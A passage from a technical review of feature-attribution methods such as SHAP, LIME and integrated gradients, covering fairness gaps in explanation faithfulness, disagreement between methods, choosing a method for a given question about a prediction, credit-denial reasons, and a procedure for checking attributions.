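Long texts also make the tests harder to interpret. If a review contains ten strongly positive words, deleting any one of them may leave the prediction almost unchanged because the other nine are enough to support it. A test that deletes one to three words may show little difference between a method that found the positive words and one that didn't.

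### Groups of people

If explanations are less faithful for women than for men, a loan officer who relies on them will catch fewer of the model's mistakes about women. Dai and colleagues looked for gaps in faithfulness between men and women in German Credit and in a dataset on students' performance, and between racial groups in COMPAS. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden layers on each dataset, and repeated the experiments with five random splits of the data. They tested six explanation methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME.

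The main test was a version of PGU that added noise to every feature outside an explanation's top five. The next table shows how many of the six methods had a statistically significant gap between the groups.

| Dataset | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | sex | 3 | 0 |
| COMPAS | race | 1 | 4 |
| Student performance | sex | 0 | 3 |

Eleven of the 36 comparisons showed a gap, while chance alone would produce about two. Seven of the 11 involved neural networks. Dai and colleagues expected this because many methods approximate the model with a straight line near the input, which is less accurate when the model is more curved. On German Credit the pattern was reversed, with three gaps for the logistic regression and none for the network.

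The German Credit result also shows a problem with the noise test. In a logistic regression, plain gradients rank the features in the same, correct order for every applicant. Dai and colleagues found no difference between men and women in how well the gradients matched the coefficients, yet the noise test still showed a significant gap for plain gradients. Since the noise on average shifts everyone's logit by the same amount, the gap must come from converting logits to probabilities. The same small shift in the logit moves a probability of 0.5 almost three times as far as a probability of 0.9, so a group will appear to have worse explanations if its predictions are closer to 0.5.

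The results also varied by method. Counting both the noise test and the comparison with the coefficients, SHAP had significant gaps in four of nine cases, integrated gradients in three, plain gradients in two and LIME in one. There are too few cases, and the test is too flawed, to conclude that LIME is fairer than SHAP.

Dhaini and colleagues found gender gaps much more often in their tests of language models on gender identification, stereotypes and COMPAS. For gender identification, they used two versions of GECO, a dataset of sentence pairs that are identical except for words such as "he" and "she". They ran each combination of model, method and dataset five times and measured the explanations' faithfulness, complexity and sensitivity to small changes in the input.

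Of the 5,040 results, 72% showed a statistically significant gap between male and female texts. With thousands of sentences, even a small gap can be significant, so the size of the gap is more informative. In 55% of the results, the averages for male and female texts differed by at least a fifth of a standard deviation.

The dataset mattered more than the method. The share of results with a gap of at least that size ranged only from 49% for integrated gradients to 60% for integrated gradients multiplied by the input, with LIME at 57% and SHAP at 59%. On the soft-deletion tests, over 95% of the runs on the GECO datasets had a significant gap, compared with fewer than 40% on COMPAS and 20% on the stereotype sentences. The test also made a big difference. With ordinary deletion, the share of runs with a gap was 63% on COMPAS and 72% on the stereotype sentences.

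To check whether biased training data caused the gaps, the researchers trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on GECO alone, where male and female sentences are perfectly balanced. More than 80% of the runs still showed a significant gap. They conclude that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the gaps.

The experiment shows that biased pre-training isn't necessary, but the models could still be responsible. Even with balanced data, a classifier can learn to solve the GECO task by answering "female" if it finds a female word and "male" otherwise. Deleting "she" then reverses the answer, while deleting "he" changes nothing. An explanation that correctly ranks "she" first would therefore get a high comprehensiveness score, but no explanation of the male sentence could.

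The team also found that, for a given model, the different methods often favoured the same gender, which supports this explanation. The researchers infer that the model influences the direction of the gap more than the method does. Neither they nor Dai and colleagues included a random ranking among their six methods. If random rankings had shown the same gap between the groups, the likely cause would have been the model or the test.

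## Which method suits which question about a prediction?

People who explain one prediction with several methods often get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. By disagreement they mostly meant different top features, or the same features in a different order or with different signs. Twenty-four thought the scores themselves could not be compared directly between methods.

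### How often do the methods disagree?

The team compared pairs of explanations using the six measures OpenXAI uses to compare explanations with a model's coefficients. They explained neural networks and logistic regressions for COMPAS and German Credit, and an LSTM that sorts sentences from AG News, a collection of news articles, into four topics. The six methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient × input, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. The team increased the number of samples until the scores hardly changed, so random error probably accounts for little of the disagreement.

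On the COMPAS network, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which measure sensitivity, consistently agreed with each other, as did gradient × input and integrated gradients, which measure contribution. The sensitivity methods consistently disagreed with the contribution methods. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, perhaps because its larger number of features allows more possible rankings.

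On AG News, the team compared each method's top 11 words, a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words were in the same position in both lists. This measure is strict, as two random rankings of 44 words would match in only about 2% of positions. Plain gradients and gradient × input shared 61% of their top words in any order, compared with 25% expected by chance. KernelSHAP's rank correlations with the other methods were 0.2 to 0.4, while LIME's were 0.4 to 0.6.

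To find out how people settle such conflicts, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations from the COMPAS network. For each pair of methods, Krishna and colleagues chose the defendant whose two rankings were most alike, yet participants answered 68% of the time that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Participants then chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in 7% of those that involved it. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, another third were that an explanation matched intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data.

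None of these reasons is evidence about this particular network, and a match with intuition shows only that an explanation is plausible. Of the 14 participants who met disagreements in their work, half relied on personal rules of thumb, 36% had no way to resolve them, and 14% would measure faithfulness. One participant gave the more useful answer that the choice depended on whether they wanted to compare the person with a baseline or understand the model's behaviour close to that person.

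### Is agreement evidence of faithfulness?

Explanation methods that agree can all make the same mistake. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tested this on internal features of GPT-2 Small. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained small classifiers to predict the sentiment of SST-2 sentences from these features, then explained the classifiers.

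For the linear classifier, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input gave identical scores, as they must for a linear model when they share a baseline. For a small neural network, their pairwise rank correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

The researchers then changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how far each change shifted its next-word prediction toward "wonderful" or "awful". For the neural network's explanations, the correlation between a feature's score and the size of this effect was 0.28 for both SHAP and integrated gradients, and 0.20 for gradient × input. The correlations with the direction of the effect were slightly negative, and none was statistically significant.

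This is good evidence that agreement between attributions does not validate a claim about the language model. It is weaker evidence that the attributions were unfaithful, because they explained the small classifier and the effects came from GPT-2. A perfect explanation of the classifier could fail this test if the classifier relied on features that GPT-2 hardly uses to predict the next word.

A second test used 100 pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. When the researchers added a clause with a clear sentiment, the attributions identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the sentiment word, SHAP reached only 0.52. Attributions may therefore be a poor way to explain a prediction that depends on what is missing from a text, such as why a lukewarm review was not classified as positive.

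Agreement also depends on how the developer trained the model. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained models with a penalty for disagreement between two explanation methods. On three datasets, this increased agreement on new data, including between methods not used in the penalty. The explanations of such a model agree partly because its developer optimised for agreement, so their agreement isn't an independent check.

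Agreement between methods is more useful for checking that the software ran correctly. LIME with small Gaussian noise should match SmoothGrad with the same noise, so a large gap between them is a sign of too few samples or a mistake in the settings.

### Four questions and suitable methods

The no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues implies that no single explanation is accurate for every kind of change to an input, so users have to decide what they want to know about a prediction before they choose a method.

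| Question | Suitable method | What to decide first | Matching test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would a small change do? | plain gradients, or LIME with small noise and no bins | how small | small noise |
| Why does this applicant's score differ from a typical one? | SHAP, or integrated gradients with the multiplication | the baseline or background sample | replacement with reference values |
| Which words is the prediction resting on? | text LIME or SHAP | what replaces a deleted word | comprehensiveness and sufficiency |
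| Does the model use this protected attribute at all? | direct tests of the model | which people to test | the direct test itself |

### What would a small change do?

Plain gradients suit this question because a slope measures the effect of a small change. In the credit example, the slope for income is 2, so raising income by 0.05 raises the logit by 0.10 and the repayment probability from 0.634 to 0.657. SHAP's score for income can't predict this effect, since Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same score is compatible with a rise or a fall in the prediction. If the slope varies a lot between nearby points, SmoothGrad or LIME with small noise is better. If the model doesn't provide gradients, only LIME will work. The noise should be about as large as the change the user has in mind.

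Someone interested in only one or two features can change them and rerun the model instead of computing an attribution. This shows exactly how that change affects the prediction. It is also the safer choice for categorical features, which can't change by small amounts, and for decision trees, whose gradients are zero almost everywhere.

A rejected applicant may instead want to know what would get the loan approved. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) matches common questions with types of explanation, and for this one it recommends counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that get a different decision. If the bank approves applicants with a repayment probability of at least 0.7, our applicant needs another 0.30 on the logit scale. Raising income by 0.15 or lowering debt by 0.30 would be enough. A longer credit history alone would not be enough, because even the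 maximum value of 1 adds only 0.15.

### Why does this applicant's score differ from a typical one?

SHAP and integrated gradients can explain why a model's output for an applicant differs from its output for a typical applicant, because their scores add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the reference output. SHAP is the natural choice for decision trees or a varied background sample. Integrated gradients is quicker for a neural network with a single sensible baseline. Either explanation is incomplete unless it states the reference, because "typical" can mean different things.

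With a cut-off of 0.7, the bank would also have refused the reference applicant from the earlier examples, whose repayment probability is 0.657. Comparing the refused applicant with that person therefore explains the difference in their scores, but not the refusal. Suppose another applicant, with an income of 0.6, debt of 0.45 and a credit history of 0.2, is only just approved.

| Reference | Income | Debt | Credit history | Sum |
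|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (probability 0.657) | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Applicant just above the cut-off (0.701) | −0.10 | −0.45 | 0.25 | −0.30 |

Income counts in our applicant's favor in the first comparison and against them in the second. A letter that lists every factor below the standard would therefore include income only if the bank used the second reference.

This matters in the United States, where creditors must tell applicants the principal reasons for refusing them credit. Shanklin and colleagues describe two benchmarks that the official interpretation of the rules gives as examples: the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the average among all applicants. They prefer a reference close to the passing score, because a refusal notice should show applicants where they fell short. The financial regulator withdrew its guidance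 on complex algorithms in 2025, but the duty to give reasons still applies.

Even with a good reference, SHAP's ranking may not identify the most useful factor to correct. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure, proposed by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, that reports the factors with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the joint effect equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove the full 4, and the notice gives the applicant no reason to check that figure for mistakes.

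Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone has the opposite weakness. If the model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors score zero. A lender that wants applicants to find errors should therefore report SHAP scores and also test single corrections.

### Which words is the prediction resting on?

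Deleting words is the most direct way to test whether a prediction depends on them, and text LIME and SHAP both build their scores from deletions. The user still has to choose between comprehensiveness, which tests whether the prediction depends on the words, and sufficiency, which tests whether those words alone are enough to produce it.

For a short sentence, LIME at its default kernel width gives roughly the effect of deleting each word while keeping the others. SHAP is better for dividing the total difference between the predictions for the sentence and for an empty text among the words. For a review that repeats its verdict many times, the scores need to come from texts with many words missing. This requires more queries and, for LIME, a wider kernel.

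Deletion is usually preferable, but a developer who suspects that BERT relies on a single accidental token should also try the gradient norm, which found planted tokens more reliably than LIME did. Because the norm has no sign, the developer should then delete or replace the token to see whether the score for the predicted class rises or falls.

### Does the model use this protected attribute at all?

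Attribution scores don't reliably show whether a model uses a feature. If SHAP's background sample contains only women, a female applicant's score for sex is exactly zero under independent replacement, however much the model relies on sex. Conditional replacement can give a nonzero score to a column that the model never uses.

A direct test of whether a model uses a protected attribute is to change only that attribute in real applicants' records and compare the outputs. If the attribute is one-hot encoded, all its columns have to change together. Any difference in output proves that the model uses the attribute. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the attribute may matter only for people outside the sample. If it affects 1% of applicants, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

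The test can't detect indirect discrimination. A model with no column for sex can still disadvantage women through occupation or working hours, so the bank also has to compare decisions and error rates between groups. Attributions can help the bank find columns to investigate.

An outside auditor also shouldn't accept attributions as proof that a model does not discriminate. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates against real applicants but behaves harmlessly on the unrealistic rows that LIME and KernelSHAP create. A developer can also give the auditor a different model from the one in use. For reasons like these, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) concludes that post hoc audits cannot certify a model as fair. Changing one attribute of a real applicant produces an input that is harder to detect as a test than LIME's random changes,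 but the auditor still needs to know that the tested model is the one making the decisions.

### Should users average several methods?

Averaging looks like a way to avoid choosing. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) made an early case for it, borrowed from the practice of combining several models' predictions. If every method estimates the same true explanation, then for squared errors

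error of the average = average error − spread of the methods around their average.

Suppose a feature's true score is 0.3 and two methods estimate 0.2 and 0.5. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04, which average 0.025. Averaging the two estimates gives 0.35, which has a squared error of only 0.0025.

But the argument works only if the methods all estimate the same true explanation, and these don't. In the credit example, the gradient gives the exact slopes, (2, −1, 0.5), and SHAP gives the exact contributions, (0.10, −0.50, 0.30). Their average, (1.05, −0.75, 0.40), measures neither slopes nor contributions.

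The ranking also depends on how the user scales the scores before averaging. Averaging the raw scores ranks income first. Dividing each list by the sum of its absolute scores before averaging gives (0.34, −0.42, 0.24), which ranks debt first. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends putting the scores from all methods on a common scale before averaging. That stops the method with the largest numbers from dominating, but it doesn't make slopes and contributions the same quantity.

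In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) combine methods without assuming a true explanation. For each prediction, they find the weighted average of the methods' attributions that scores best on a chosen quality measure, such as infidelity. They prove that any weighted average scores at least as well as the weighted mean of its members' scores. The best weights also score at least as well as the best single method on the samples used to find them, because giving that method all the weight is one of the options.

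This is a good argument for averaging once the user has chosen a measure, but choosing a measure already decides which question the explanation answers. Measuring infidelity with small noise would lead to different weights than measuring it with features set to a baseline. Improving one property can also worsen another. In Decker and colleagues' experiments on five image networks, the average tuned for low infidelity was less stable than a simple average on four of them.

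*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) averages rankings instead of scores and lowers the rank of features that get opposite signs from different methods. That may remove some errors, but opposite signs can both be right, as when SHAP and very local LIME score "good" in "not good". Averaging several runs of the same method with the same settings is safer, because it reduces random error without changing what the scores mean.

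### A short checking procedure

Kim and colleagues treat claims based on SHAP as hypotheses. In their system, a language model drafts an explanation, and the system then edits the input to test its claims. If the draft identifies a feature as the reason for a decision, changing that feature should change the decision. In a computer game, 46% of the predictions of behaviour made from the final explanations were correct, compared with 17% without the tests. On COMPAS, German Credit and a diabetes dataset, the tests made almost no difference (70% against 71%, with 50% expected by chance). A single edit can also wrongly refute a claim when two features can substitute for each other.

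The following steps apply the same idea to attributions.

1. State the question, including which output the explanation is about and how large a change matters.
2. Fix the baseline or background sample, and use the same one for every method that measures contributions.
3. Compare the results with random scores. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP and LIME scored 0.29 and 0.31 on wine data on a faithfulness measure with a maximum of 1. These look poor, but random scores got about zero.
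4. Run one test that matches the question and one that doesn't. A poor result on the matching test is a reason to reject the explanation or look for a fault. A poor result on the other test shows which further conclusions the explanation can't support.
5. Repeat any method that uses random sampling with new seeds. If the top features change, use more samples before interpreting them.
6. Report the settings together with the scores.

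If two methods still disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. The next steps are to compare their baselines and how they remove features, and to rerun each method with more computation. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks is evidence about the methods themselves.

Their ten-item reporting checklist includes the settings, a measure of faithfulness, a measure of stability and at least one randomisation check. In one such check, the user replaces the model's trained weights with random ones and generates the explanation again. The explanation should change substantially, because otherwise it can't depend on what the model has learned. Sarpong and Commey list published results in which plain gradients and integrated gradients pass this check, but they list no results for KernelSHAP or LIME, so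 users of those two would have to run it themselves.
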